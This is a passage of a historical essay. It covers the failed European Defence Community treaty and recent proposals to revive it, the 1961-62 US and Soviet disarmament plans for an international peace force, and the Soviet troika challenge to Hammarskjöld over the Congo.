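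The Commissariat would run the army from day to day. Its nine members, no more than two from any country, would decide by majority and take no instructions from governments. A Council of one minister from each state would sit above it. The Council would generally have to be unanimous to give the Commissariat directives, but a two-thirds majority would be enough on some subjects, such as the arms programmes. The Council would also have to agree unanimously on the total budget, each country's contribution, the length of military service and the most senior appointments. Where a two-thirds majority was required, such as for dividing the spending, any five governments could outvote the sixth. The same majority could overrule a state that objected to where the Commissariat stationed troops on its soil.

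The Commissariat would also buy the weapons, normally from the lowest bidder in any member country. Nobody in the six countries could make, import or export war materials without a licence from it. These materials ranged from machine guns to atomic weapons, so a French bomb programme would have needed one. The Council would have to agree unanimously before anyone could make the most dangerous weapons in "strategically exposed areas", which in practice meant West Germany.

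The treaty set fines of up to 50 times the value of the goods for firms and individuals that made arms without a licence, but its measures against a disobedient government were weaker. The Commissariat could take a member state that failed in its duties to the Community's court, whose judgments would be enforceable under that state's own laws. The main safeguard against a disobedient government was the mixing of the units.

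The six governments agreed that NATO's Supreme Commander, an American general, would have full powers over the European army in wartime. This settled the question of who would command, which had troubled every plan for a League or UN force, but it relied on an outside power that all six trusted more than they trusted one another.

### Six parliaments and one vote

All six states had to ratify the treaty. If each parliament had an independent 90 per cent chance of approving it, the chance that all six would approve it was about 53 per cent (0.9 to the sixth power). Any treaty that every signatory must ratify has this problem, but it is worse when legislators have to give up something as valuable as an army.

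West Germany and the three smallest members ratified in 1953 and 1954. The Germans had a strong incentive because the Allies had made the end of the occupation conditional on the treaty. Italy waited to see what France would do. Successive French governments put off the vote because they lacked a reliable majority, even after US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened in December 1953 to reconsider American policy if the project failed.

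Pleven, by then defence minister, was still defending his idea in November 1953, but with a different argument. He classed Germany among the "pacific countries" and said that a European army would never be dragged into a war of revenge, according to Papers Past's *European Army Plan*. This may have reassured some deputies, but it also weakened the original reason for merging the armies, since a peaceful Germany could be trusted with its own national army.

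Pierre Mendès France became prime minister in June 1954 and in August asked the other members for far-reaching changes to the treaty. According to the legal scholar Robert Schütze's *On Reviving the 1952 European Defence Community* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the four states that had ratified it refused and made a counterproposal, which the French parliament also would not support. On 30 August the Assembly passed a preliminary motion that ended the debate before deputies could vote on the treaty. The motion passed by 319 votes to 264, according to Pesole's *That boost needed by the European Defence Community*, so it would have failed if 28 deputies had changed sides. Mendès France had not staked his government on the outcome, and his ministers abstained.

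### A German army after all

Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, began looking for an alternative within days, and the governments signed new agreements in Paris on 23 October, less than eight weeks after the vote. West Germany would have its own army and join NATO. West Germany and Italy would also join a 1948 defence pact between Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which was renamed the Western European Union. West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and Britain promised to keep troops on the Continent.

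The Italian chamber, which had never voted on the earlier treaty, approved the new agreements two months later, as the Camera dei Deputati's *Seduta di giovedì 23 dicembre 1954* (1954) records. By 5 May 1955 every signatory had ratified, with larger parliamentary majorities than the European army had received. Approval was again difficult in France, where the Assembly voted down part of the package on 24 December and approved it six days later by 287 to 260.

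### Why France refused

The Assembly that had stopped the European army in August thus accepted in December the German national army that Pleven had designed the scheme to prevent. This makes it hard to blame the August vote mainly on fear of German soldiers. That fear led some deputies to oppose the treaty because it would create a German army, but it led others to support the treaty as a way to contain one.

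The change in the Soviet threat does not fully explain the outcome either. Stalin died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea stopped that July, so the alarm of 1950 had faded and a great sacrifice seemed less necessary. But the threat was no greater in December 1954 than in August.

Finabel (2026), an organisation that helps European armies work together, considers the growing strength of Gaullists and Communists in the French National Assembly decisive in the treaty's defeat. Communists opposed any Western rearmament of Germany, while Gaullists objected above all to losing the French army. The Socialists, whose votes the treaty needed, split almost evenly. Governments that depended on both supporters and opponents of the treaty had good reason to delay, and the delay gave the opposition two years to grow. These divisions made the treaty vulnerable, but they do not fully explain its defeat,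 because they did not prevent the Paris agreements from passing.

Three things changed between the two votes: France would now keep its army, Britain would be a full member, and the deputies knew that their allies would rearm Germany whether or not France agreed.

Britain's absence seriously weakened the Community. Finabel cites the view that it left France afraid of being locked into an organisation that Germany would dominate. Churchill had called for a European army in 1950, but after returning to power in 1951 he kept Britain out of it. Britain promised to help the Community in a war, but this did not change the balance of power within it.

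The war in Indochina made this fear worse because French troops in Asia would not count toward France's weight in the Council. After a transition, each country's weight would be the average of its share of the budget and its share of the soldiers. If France paid 28 per cent of the costs but supplied only 20 per cent of the soldiers, its weight would be 24 per cent. Germany had no colonies, so all of its soldiers would count. The war ended in July 1954, a month before the vote, but France still had an empire to defend. The ceasefire also reduced France's need for American military aid, and with it Washington's influence.

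The loss of the national army probably did the most to defeat the treaty, because it turned each of these other worries into a reason to vote no. A deputy who distrusted Germany, doubted Britain or expected trouble in the colonies had more to fear if France could no longer act alone. Schütze notes that historians also count dependence on an American commander among the causes. It cannot have been decisive by itself, since the Paris agreements relied on NATO too.

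An intergovernmental arrangement passed because it required much less of parliaments. They did not have to abolish anything, and France would still have its own army and British help if Germany later became dangerous. The European army would have been a better safeguard against a future German government, but only because it would have been hard to leave. The treaty was to last 50 years, and French deputies had to consider that it would limit their own country's freedom as well as Germany's.

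### Reviving the treaty

Seventy years later, doubts about American protection have revived the idea. The legal scholar Fabbrini (2024) argued in *European Defense Integration after Trump's Re-Election* that the treaty could still enter into force if France and Italy ratified it, because the other four signatories never withdrew. ALCIDE (2025), a group of academics and policymakers, took up the proposal.

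In Italy, Borghi, Renzi and colleagues introduced a bill to ratify the treaty in the Senate in February 2025 (*Ratifica ed esecuzione del Trattato che istituisce la Comunità europea di difesa*, 2025). They stress that the French vote of 1954 was procedural, so France could in theory resume ratification where it left off. Mauro Del Barba presented a similar bill in the lower house on 3 April (Camera dei Deputati, 2025).

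Schütze calls the plan a legal fantasy. Under the law of treaties, a later agreement between the same parties on the same subject can end an earlier one, and he thinks the Western European Union ended the EDC treaty this way. He adds that the treaty was meant to last 50 years, so it would have expired in 2004 if it had taken effect on time. Fabbrini and two colleagues reply in *Reviving the EDC Treaty is Legally Feasible* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Western European Union only revised an older pact, and that states abandoning a treaty say so openly. They also suggest appointing a French general as NATO's Supreme Commander, to remove what they consider the biggest obstacle in France.

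Schütze's legal argument is stronger, since the 1954 agreements settled exactly the questions that the European army was meant to settle. The dispute may matter less than it appears to, because Fabbrini and his colleagues accept that Germany could invoke changed circumstances to withdraw. Two ratifications therefore could not create a common army against the wishes of the present German government.

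Fear of German power has also returned. Fabbrini and his colleagues cite projections that by 2030 the German army will be larger than the French and British forces combined. In September 2026 Manfred Weber, the German leader of the centre-right group in the European Parliament, called for reviving the treaty idea. OglioPoNews' *Weber rispolvera la “Ced”* (2026) reports that he worries the far-right Alternative für Deutschland might one day control a greatly strengthened German army. Weber wants joint commands, drones and satellites so closely connected that no nationalist government could separate them, much as leaving the euro would now be ruinous. Pleven made nearly the same argument in 1950, but as a Frenchman worried about Germany.

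Governments are mostly moving the other way. The European Union has relaxed its fiscal rules to let members spend more on their own forces, and France and Germany have scrapped their joint combat aircraft project. European Movement Italy's *Europe's sleep and the strategic choices for its future* (2026) describes broad agreement among EU leaders not to reopen the Union's treaties before 2029. Even in Italy, the government opposed motions to end national vetoes in EU decisions, and the lower house rejected them on 1 December 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. The next day, bankingnews.gr's *European Army* (2026) listed legal hurdles, national control of defence and NATO's likely reaction among the obstacles to a European army. The old treaty would also still need ratification by France, which elects a new president in 2027.

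## A peace force for a disarmed world: the US and Soviet plans of 1961 and 1962

In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union, though not allies, agreed on paper to go much further than the six allied governments that had tried to merge their armies. They endorsed general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of all national armed forces beyond those needed for internal order, and an international peace force to protect the disarmed states from one another. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed the disarmament at the UN in September 1959, to be completed within four years.

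### The principles of September 1961

John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, negotiated in Washington in June 1961, Moscow in July and New York in September. During those months, East Germany closed the border in Berlin and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. The US and Soviet governments still sent the General Assembly eight principles on 20 September, in *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961).

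States would disarm in stages with fixed time limits, and no stage could give any state a military advantage. An International Disarmament Organization would send inspectors with "unrestricted access without veto". In 1946, by contrast, Molotov had wanted inspectors to answer to the Security Council, where his government had a veto. States would also supply "agreed manpower" for a peace force, which would have "agreed types of armaments" and be able to deter or suppress any use of arms that violated the UN Charter.

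Both governments could sign largely because the word "agreed" left open how many soldiers the force would have, which weapons they would carry and who would command them. McCloy and Zorin also left out a sentence about checking the weapons that states kept, and exchanged letters about it instead. The statement was not binding. The evening before, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the White House that the Americans could live with it, but that it was "not a disarmament agreement or plan", according to the notes to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*.

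The final text used wording from both sides. McCloy's first draft, written in June and included in the US State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions*, called for "controlled universal disarmament" together with reliable ways of settling disputes and keeping the peace. The final text kept those conditions but used Khrushchev's name for the goal. Each government also wanted to look more peaceful than the other. *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020) recounts that Kennedy preferred smaller steps, such as a ban on nuclear tests, but Soviet propaganda, allied pressure and world opinion pushed his administration towards a complete plan.

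NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* reported that diplomats at the UN considered the statement a major breakthrough, although the two governments could not yet agree on who should take part in the next talks. They later settled on a committee of eighteen nations, which met in Geneva in March 1962. France was a member but did not take part, and Communist China was not on the committee.

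### Two timetables

The Soviet delegation presented a draft treaty on 15 March. The Americans followed on 18 April with a less formal outline, which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) prints in full.

| | Soviet draft, as first presented | American outline |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 15 months: no more missiles, bombers, submarines or other means of delivering nuclear weapons; no foreign bases; 1.7 million troops each | 3 years: 30 per cent fewer major weapons of every type; 2.1 million troops each; no new nuclear material for weapons |
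| Second stage | 15 months: no more nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; 1 million troops each | 3 years: half the remaining major weapons; 1.05 million troops each; some bases closed |
| Third stage | 1 year: no more armies | An agreed period, as short as possible: no more nuclear weapons or armies |
| What remains | Police with light firearms | Forces for internal order with agreed non-nuclear arms, and a strong peace force |

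The Soviet total came to four years because the draft allowed six months to set up the inspectorate.

Each plan favoured the country that proposed it. The Soviet first stage would have removed the American bombers, missiles and overseas bases within 15 months, while 1.7 million Soviet troops remained on the same continent as Western Europe. The American plan would have preserved existing advantages by cutting both sides' weapons by the same percentage. If one side began with a hypothetical 1,000 missiles and the other with 200, they would have 700 and 140 after three years, and 350 and 70 after six, still a ratio of five to one. According to United Nations records, the Soviet side complained in a 1962 General Assembly debate that the United States had several thousand nuclear delivery vehicles, so a 30 per cent cut would hardly affect its ability to launch a surprise attack.

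The American outline also gave the United States several ways to stop disarming. The second stage could not begin until every "militarily significant" state had joined, which surely included China, whose Communist government the United States did not recognise. If a major power objected that the conditions for moving to the next stage had not been met, the question would go to the Security Council, where the usual veto would presumably apply. Either superpower could then have halted disarmament after the first stage, with 70 per cent of its major weapons left, or after the second, with 35 per cent.

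Both plans shared some legal provisions with the federalists' designs. They required states to pass laws punishing individuals who broke at least some of the rules, though national courts would try the cases. The American plan also required every state, from the second stage onwards, to accept the authority of the International Court of Justice over legal disputes.

### Who would serve, command and decide

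The American outline gives the peace force a purpose and a starting date but little else. During the first stage, governments would negotiate its mission, size, location, command, training, supplies, finances and weapons. They would also consider whether they could quickly conclude the Article 43 agreements that the Military Staff Committee had failed to settle. The force would start work in the first year of the second stage and grow during the third until "no state could challenge it". States would provide the soldiers, but the outline does not say whether they would serve in national units or as individuals.

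The Soviet draft is more specific, and the force it describes is much weaker. States would sign Article 43 agreements before the treaty took effect, and their contingents would stay at home in their national armies, under national commanders. Once those armies were disbanded, the Security Council would have only national police units with light firearms. Western, Communist and neutral representatives would command them jointly and all have to agree.

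The Soviet draft left enforcement to the Security Council, where it would be subject to the veto. The Americans had not decided whether to do the same. In another 1962 debate, according to United Nations records, a delegate worried that any of the five permanent members could veto the use of the force even after all five had disarmed. Without a veto, governments would have to agree on whether the General Assembly should decide instead, and by what majority.

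Disarmament would have changed the effect of the veto, because the peace force could defeat a disarmed great power. The veto would protect the five states that held it from the force. If it were abolished, a hostile majority could send the force against them when they no longer had armies. The Soviet Union already distrusted UN troops. Musto notes that it blamed the UN operation in the Congo for the overthrow and murder of Patrice Lumumba, the country's first prime minister.

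The American disarmament agency commissioned a study of these problems, part of which appeared as *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965). Its author had little patience with Clark and Sohn's solution, which was to limit each nationality to 3 per cent of the force, bar citizens of the twelve most populous countries from the top command, and keep bases out of those countries. Sohn suggested islands such as Iceland, Malta and Ceylon for the bases. He also wanted a committee of five or seven people, preferably from small countries, to command the force, so that the soldiers would not come to worship a Caesar. The study's author objected that nobody had shown that small countries could supply such commanders or that a committee could command an army.

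The study's more damaging objection is that a force no state can challenge must be able to get weapons even if the countries that make them refuse to supply them, so it needs some control over their factories. The study also questioned the French Foreign Legion, the favourite model of those who wanted UN volunteers. The Legion has mostly French officers, takes orders from the French government and usually rewards foreign recruits with French nationality, whereas a UN legion would have no country behind it. Even France had disbanded paratroop battalions in 1961 because it feared a mutiny.

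*Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force*, by the American strategist Thomas Schelling, left the political side just as open. Schelling did not even rule out that a distrustful authority might appoint generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion.

### Atomic bombs for the peace force

British and American officials considered giving the force nuclear weapons. In 1958 Duncan Sandys, the British defence minister, secretly proposed a World Peace Authority armed with small nuclear weapons, perhaps made in its own factories, in case a disarmed state cheated. In the summer of 1961 McCloy's draft plan called for the destruction of all weapons of mass destruction. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, wanted to delete the phrase because the peace force might need such weapons. Rusk supported him, and no one objected at a meeting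 of senior officials on 17 August.

The disarmament programme that Kennedy took to the UN in September, summarised in the US government's *Freedom From War* (1961), made an exception for whatever arms the peace force required. The 1962 US outline would have eliminated only the nuclear weapons at states' "disposal", which left room for the UN to have some.

Zorin accused the Americans of planning to prolong the nuclear threat indefinitely. In June 1962 the American delegate, Arthur Dean, replied that his government had not decided to arm the force with nuclear weapons but would not rule it out. He asked whether the world would want the peace force never to use nuclear weapons if an irresponsible group had hidden bombs or made new ones. A force without them, he said, would "keep the mice in their cages" while the lions roamed free. Britain agreed that it was "no good creating a world safe for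 bandits", while India wanted the force to have only light arms. Canada warned that the West looked as if it wanted to keep the nuclear threat for ever. Some American newspapers imagined the force invading the United States.

### How strong is strong enough

Dean and Zorin each made part of a good argument. Suppose every state has promised to destroy its bombs, but one has hidden 20 warheads, half of which would reach a city if fired.

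| The peace force has | Against the state with 20 hidden warheads | Against a state that kept its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Rifles | Cannot act | Can occupy only a weak state |
| A large conventional army and air force | Can invade, at the risk of ten cities | Can occupy any state |
| 50 warheads at 50 separate bases | Can threaten retaliation even after losing 20 bases | Can occupy or destroy any state |

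The conventional force could try to bomb the warheads first. If it destroyed 16 of the 20, the remaining four would still destroy two cities on average. To do much better, it would have to know where every hidden warhead was.

With 50 warheads, the force could probably deter the cheat, because at least 30 would survive even if every hidden warhead destroyed a base. But whoever controlled those 50 warheads could also dictate to every honest government. Even if nobody had hidden anything, the force would have to be large enough to deter a government with the biggest stock that inspectors might have missed, so 50 warheads would be too few if inspectors could miss 200.

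A government that feared the force would also have a reason to hide a few bombs as insurance, and a stronger force would give it more reason to. Better inspection would reduce the number of warheads a state could hide, and so the number the force needed. But governments would still fear the force, because if no state could challenge it, it could overthrow any of them, even with only conventional weapons.

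James Conant had earlier seen both the appeal and the danger of giving an international force nuclear weapons. In May 1944, according to Musto, he sketched a plan for an international commission to hold a nuclear arsenal in Canada, with an air force and 10,000 men to guard it, but kept the idea to himself. In October 1945 he told Grenville Clark that the bomb was an ideal weapon for an international force, but that "some ideology or some leader" might capture the small group in charge of it.

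Requiring several countries' consent before the force used its bombs would make a coup harder but bring back the veto. Zorin's force, armed only with rifles, would have avoided the danger of a world tyranny, but it could not have enforced disarmament against anyone with hidden nuclear weapons. The Americans accepted the danger without explaining how to control it. Only their force could have done what the joint principles required.

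### Whether either side meant it

Probably neither government expected to carry out its plan. Rusk's description of the principles suggests this, as does the Kennedy administration's private decision to leave the nuclear question open because an answer "would affect our position in other areas". Musto thinks the dispute over arming the force had an "overtly propagandist feel" and calls the whole plan improbable. Moscow can hardly have expected Washington to accept the Soviet draft, which asked it to give up its bombers and bases in little more than a year.

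Some of the work went beyond propaganda. In July and September 1962 the Soviet Union amended its draft to allow five years for disarmament, raised its first-stage troop limit to 1.9 million, and adopted a 30 per cent cut in conventional weapons. It also offered to let both superpowers keep a few long-range missiles on their own territory until the end of the second stage, and in 1965 extended this to the end of the third. The Americans revised their rules for moving between stages, according to the United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962). The two delegations also produced joint texts, including the United Nations' *Working draft of Part I of the treaty*, which covers general obligations, and *Working draft of Article 4 of Part II of the treaty*.

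Both governments risked little by making these concessions while the rest of the treaty remained out of reach, and the concessions did not settle who would control the peace force. They are better evidence that both governments wanted to keep talking than that either was ready to disarm. Both had good reason to continue, because the eighth principle allowed them to agree on individual measures without waiting for the whole programme.

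### What the talks left behind

Several measures that appeared in both plans became agreements of their own.

| Measure in both plans | Later agreement |
|---|---|
| Fast communications between heads of government | Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963 |
| No nuclear tests | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
| No weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
| No spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |

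None of these needed a peace force, and the test ban covered only the tests that were easiest to detect. Goodby, a former American diplomat, explains that underground tests would have required a negotiated system of verification. Moscow also thought that exempting underground tests would give the United States and Britain a technical advantage, but the final treaty still exempted them. United Nations records show that by 1967 the Geneva committee was giving high priority to non-proliferation.

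The larger goal remained in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament "under strict and effective international control". The last phrase closely follows the 1961 principles. The article sets no deadline for a disarmament treaty and does not mention a peace force. Near the end of the Disarmament Decade that the UN declared in 1969, a UN document found no real progress towards such a treaty.

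## An impartial official in command: the Soviet troika proposal

The Soviet draft treaty of 1962 put the peace force under three commanders who all had to agree. Khrushchev had first demanded such an arrangement in September 1960, when he called for replacing the UN Secretary-General with three officials, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral countries. The proposal became known as the troika, after the Russian sled drawn by three horses. It was aimed at Dag Hammarskjöld, a Swedish economist who had been Secretary-General since 1953, and at his handling of the UN operation in the Congo.

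### The Congo, July to September 1960

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks its army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened without the government's consent, and Katanga, the richest province, had seceded with Belgian support. Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba and President Joseph Kasavubu asked the UN for help. In July the Security Council authorised Hammarskjöld to take the "necessary steps", in consultation with the Congolese government, to provide it with military assistance until it thought its own forces could cope.

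Lumumba expected the UN troops to end Katanga's secession by force. Hammarskjöld refused to take sides in an internal conflict, and the Council backed him in August. Lumumba then accepted Soviet aircraft and trucks to move his own soldiers. On 5 September Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba in a radio broadcast, and Lumumba replied by dismissing Kasavubu.

Andrew Cordier, an American, was temporarily in charge of the UN operation. He closed the main airports to all but UN flights, and the next day he shut the radio station in the capital. He said he wanted to prevent a civil war. The orders applied equally to both rivals, but they hurt Lumumba far more. Kasavubu could still broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river, where the president was a friend. Lumumba was the better orator but now had no transmitter, and many of his loyal troops were too far away to reach the capital except by air.

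Kasavubu had told Cordier in advance that he meant to dismiss Lumumba. The UN also provided money for the overdue wages of soldiers in the capital, which strengthened their chief of staff, Joseph Mobutu, shortly before he seized power on 14 September. Historians who have studied American diplomatic cables from that summer conclude that Hammarskjöld and Cordier both wanted Lumumba out of office. UN soldiers guarded Lumumba's house that autumn, but Mobutu's men captured him after he left it, and his enemies in Katanga killed him in January 1961.

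### Khrushchev's case

Khrushchev presented the troika to the General Assembly on 23 September in a speech of two hours and twenty minutes, according to InDepthNews' *Flashback to the Historic 15th UN General Assembly Session*. He accused Hammarskjöld of following the colonialists' line. The United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960) records his fuller explanation on 3 October.

Khrushchev based part of his case on representation. He said that more than a billion of the world's three billion people lived in socialist countries and another billion in neutral ones, yet one man backed by the Western powers interpreted and carried out every UN decision. He also accused Hammarskjöld of using UN troops to help the colonialists against the lawful Congolese government. The accusation went well beyond the evidence, although Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, told the Assembly that morning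 that many thousands of Belgians, some of them military, were apparently still in the Congo.

Khrushchev also argued that a better Secretary-General would not solve the problem. He admitted that the West would never trust a Communist in the post, however devoted to peace, and asked why he should then trust the West's candidate. The Soviet Union had voted for Hammarskjöld twice, and in one private conversation Khrushchev called him far from the worst possible choice and said he objected to the system.

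An international army would make the problem worse. Khrushchev accepted in principle that a disarmed world would need one, but he asked who would command it. If the Secretary-General commanded it, the fate of millions would depend on one man's conscience, and capitalists, Communists and neutrals had different ideas of what conscience required.

Khrushchev made the argument in an interview with the columnist Walter Lippmann at Sochi on 10 April 1961, saying that there were neutral countries but "there are no neutral men". Lippmann took this to mean that the Soviet government no longer believed an impartial civil servant could exist in so divided a world.

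The argument applies even to honest officials. The Council's orders are general because its members often cannot agree on anything more specific. An official has to decide what the orders mean in a particular case and, where the text gives no answer, must use their own judgement of what is dangerous, lawful or urgent. That judgement will reflect the official's education, friends and politics, so even an official who follows every word of a neutral rule can carry it out in a way that favours one side.

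The Congo fits this description closely. The Council had told Hammarskjöld to consult the government, but in September two men each claimed to lead it, and his instructions did not specify which one to consult.

### Hammarskjöld's reply

In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961, Hammarskjöld (1961) answered Khrushchev without conceding that an impartial official was impossible. He agreed that the Congo mandate had left wide gaps but disagreed about what an official could do with them.

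His legal case rested on two articles of the Charter. Article 100 forbids UN staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main grounds for hiring, and geographical variety a secondary one. The Soviet Union was one of the four governments that proposed the text of Article 100 at the San Francisco conference. The conference also rejected a proposal to choose deputies in the same way as the Secretary-General, because they would have answered to the bodies that elected them.

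Hammarskjöld then distinguished two meanings of neutrality. In the first sense, a neutral official never takes a position on a political question. The League's Secretariat had worked this way, and its first head, Eric Drummond, never addressed the League's Assembly. But Article 98 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council and the General Assembly give the Secretary-General political tasks, so he could not always avoid controversy. In the second sense, a neutral official carries out such tasks without being influenced by any national interest or ideology. Hammarskjöld thought this was both possible and required.

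Hammarskjöld said an international official did not have to be "a neuter" without sympathies or ideals. The official had to be aware of his own reactions and keep them from affecting what he did, as a judge must. Two weeks later, Hammarskjöld told a press conference that no man was neutral, but that a man of integrity could take neutral action.

He considered returning every disputed question to the Council instead, and did so when he could. Often, however, the members could not agree on an answer, and they had not cancelled the original order. Refusing to carry it out would then have meant disobeying a valid decision because a minority disliked how it was working.

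Hammarskjöld also described ways to leave less to his own judgement. He looked to the Charter, international law and earlier UN resolutions, consulted ambassadors in private, and relied on an advisory committee for the Congo whose members held different political views. These precautions were sensible, but no member of the committee could stop him.

### Motive and effect

Hammarskjöld and Khrushchev were partly arguing about different things. Hammarskjöld defended the motives of officials, while the strongest version of Khrushchev's argument concerns the effects of their actions. The closures of September 1960 show why an official with impartial motives can still act in a way that favors one side.

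| What the UN does | Effect on Kasavubu | Effect on Lumumba |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the airports and the radio station | Can still broadcast from Brazzaville | Cannot broadcast or fly in loyal troops |
| Closes only the radio station | Keeps Brazzaville, but may face those troops | Can fly in troops but not broadcast |
| Leaves everything open | May face both the troops and the broadcasts | Can use both |

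Any decision Cordier made would have helped one of the two men, even if he had no preference between them, so the effect of the closures does not by itself prove bias. A better test is whether he would have given the same orders if they had ruined Kasavubu and spared Lumumba. That is doubtful, because he knew of the dismissal in advance and apparently wanted Lumumba gone. One official's failure does not show that all must fail, so Hammarskjöld's principle still stands, but his confidence that officials were living up to it looks too high.

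The principle has another weakness as a basis for an enforcement authority, which is that other people cannot check whether an official has followed it. By Hammarskjöld's standard, an official has done his duty if he knows himself to be free of improper influence. A government deciding whether to disarm would have to rely on the conscience of a stranger, as Khrushchev said. The comparison with judges is weaker than it seems, because a losing party can usually appeal a judge's ruling, and nobody could have reviewed the airport order before it had taken effect.

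The Secretariat's independence from Washington was also open to doubt. Hammarskjöld acknowledged that American investigations into the loyalty of UN staff had reached a critical point in 1952 and 1953, and said the UN had successfully defended its right to choose its own staff. He did not mention that his predecessor, Trygve Lie, had dismissed American employees who refused to answer a Senate committee's questions.

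But the troika would not have been neutral in effect either, because a deadlock would have favored whichever side gained from inaction. If three officials had failed to agree in September 1960, the airports and the radio station would have stayed open, which would have suited Lumumba and Moscow. In Katanga, the same deadlock would have suited the secessionists and the Belgians, because nobody could have ordered UN troops to move against them.

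The requirement would also have applied far more often than the Security Council's veto, because the three officials would have had to agree on each order after the Council had approved a mission. If a mission needed ten important orders, and each official independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving any one of them, the chance of all ten going through would be 0.9 to the thirtieth power, or about 4 per cent.

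Khrushchev answered the charge that a troika would cause paralysis by saying that decisions in the interest of one bloc were unrealistic anyway, because that bloc could not impose them by force. Acheson had made much the same point in 1946 about punishing a great power. This is a good reason not to send UN troops against the Soviet Union, but it is a weak argument against letting them guard an airport in a country with no working government.

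Clearer orders would have helped the Congo more than either man's theory. In November 1961 the Council authorised force to remove foreign mercenaries from Katanga, and by January 1963 UN troops had ended the secession. Officials still used their own judgement, but the Council had settled the largest question for them. The Council could give such clear orders only because no permanent member vetoed them.

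### The test-ban inspectors

The Soviet Union soon applied the idea to arms control. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva since 1958, and had agreed that a single neutral administrator would run the inspection system. The talks resumed on 21 March 1961. *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described them as closer to success at that point than any disarmament negotiation since long before the Second World War. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, opened by demanding three administrators who could act only together. Menzies told Australians in *Statement by the Prime Minister* that the Soviet Union had accepted the single administrator more than a year earlier.

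The American delegation did not know what to make of it. On 24 March the chief negotiator, Dean, in *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, sent Washington five guesses:

- Moscow wanted the Americans to break off the talks and take the blame.
- It was stalling, or bargaining for fewer inspections.
- It wanted an excuse to end the talks itself.
- It feared that a single administrator would become a precedent for general disarmament.
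- It had no firm plan and was embarrassed at having accepted one neutral official in Geneva while rejecting another in New York.

The last two fit the timing best, since the Soviet position changed after the Congo crisis. At Vienna in June, Khrushchev told Kennedy that the Congo had confirmed his belief in the troika. But he also said that inspection before complete disarmament was a form of espionage, so a trustworthy administrator might not have satisfied him.

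Dean thought the West had already offered enough protection through a control commission with four members from each side and three neutrals. If the commission decided by simple majority, either side would have needed two of the three neutrals to win a vote. The arrangement gave the blocs equal influence over policy and left one person to carry it out. This was a more workable response to Soviet distrust than a veto over each inspection.

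In April John McCloy warned in a memorandum that the three-man council would destroy any independent inspection system. He thought that if the idea spread to general disarmament, controls there would be unreliable too. The State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1961) reproduces the memorandum. The idea did spread to the peace force and even to the talks on the civil war in Laos. There, according to Time's *The Three Horses*, the Soviet delegate, Georgy Pushkin, described the troika to the American Averell Harriman as three beautiful horses pulling a sled. The 1963 test ban avoided the dispute by having no inspectorate.

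### Why the neutral states refused

Most neutral governments rejected the troika, although Khrushchev was offering them a third of the UN's executive and some of them shared his anger over the Congo. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana suggested a milder version, with three deputies under one Secretary-General. On 20 September, three days before Khrushchev first proposed the troika, the General Assembly had voted 70 to none, with the Soviet bloc abstaining, for a resolution from African and Asian states that supported Hammarskjöld's work in the Congo.

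Nehru gave the most practical objection to the troika in the debate of 3 October. He agreed that the UN gave too much weight to Europe and the Americas, and he wanted the Congolese parliament to meet again and the Belgian soldiers to leave. But he argued that an executive that had to make frequent, rapid decisions could not function if its members pursued different aims. He preferred to let the Council or the Assembly set policy and one official carry it out, with organisational changes that did not require amending the Charter.

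The neutrals also had more to lose from a paralysed UN than the great powers did. Time's *A New Look at Neutralism* said they saw the organisation as the bulwark of their independence. Hammarskjöld appealed to this interest on 3 October, when he refused to resign and told the Assembly that the smaller countries needed the UN's protection most. The neutral official in a troika could have blocked an order that threatened one of those countries, but the Western or Communist official could have blocked an order that would have saved it. The neutral official would also have had to speak for countries as different as India, Yugoslavia and Ghana.

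The Soviet Union could not create the troika without amending the Charter, which the Western powers could veto. But it could veto any successor to Hammarskjöld, who died in a plane crash on 18 September 1961 on his way to negotiate a ceasefire in Katanga. Moscow at first renewed its demand for shared control, then bargained over how many senior advisers a new Secretary-General should have and how much say they would have.

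On 3 November the Assembly unanimously appointed U Thant, Burma's ambassador to the UN, as acting Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term. Thant came from a neutral country that both blocs could accept. He promised to consult a small group of senior advisers, including an American and a Soviet official, but he chose them himself and they had no veto. A year later the Soviet Union joined the other members in giving him a full term.

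## The order of steps: disarm first or inspect first

The troika dispute was about who would direct the inspectors. Since 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had also argued about when inspectors should start work. The Soviet Union wanted states to give up atomic weapons before submitting to control, and the United States wanted control first.

### Two timetables in 1946

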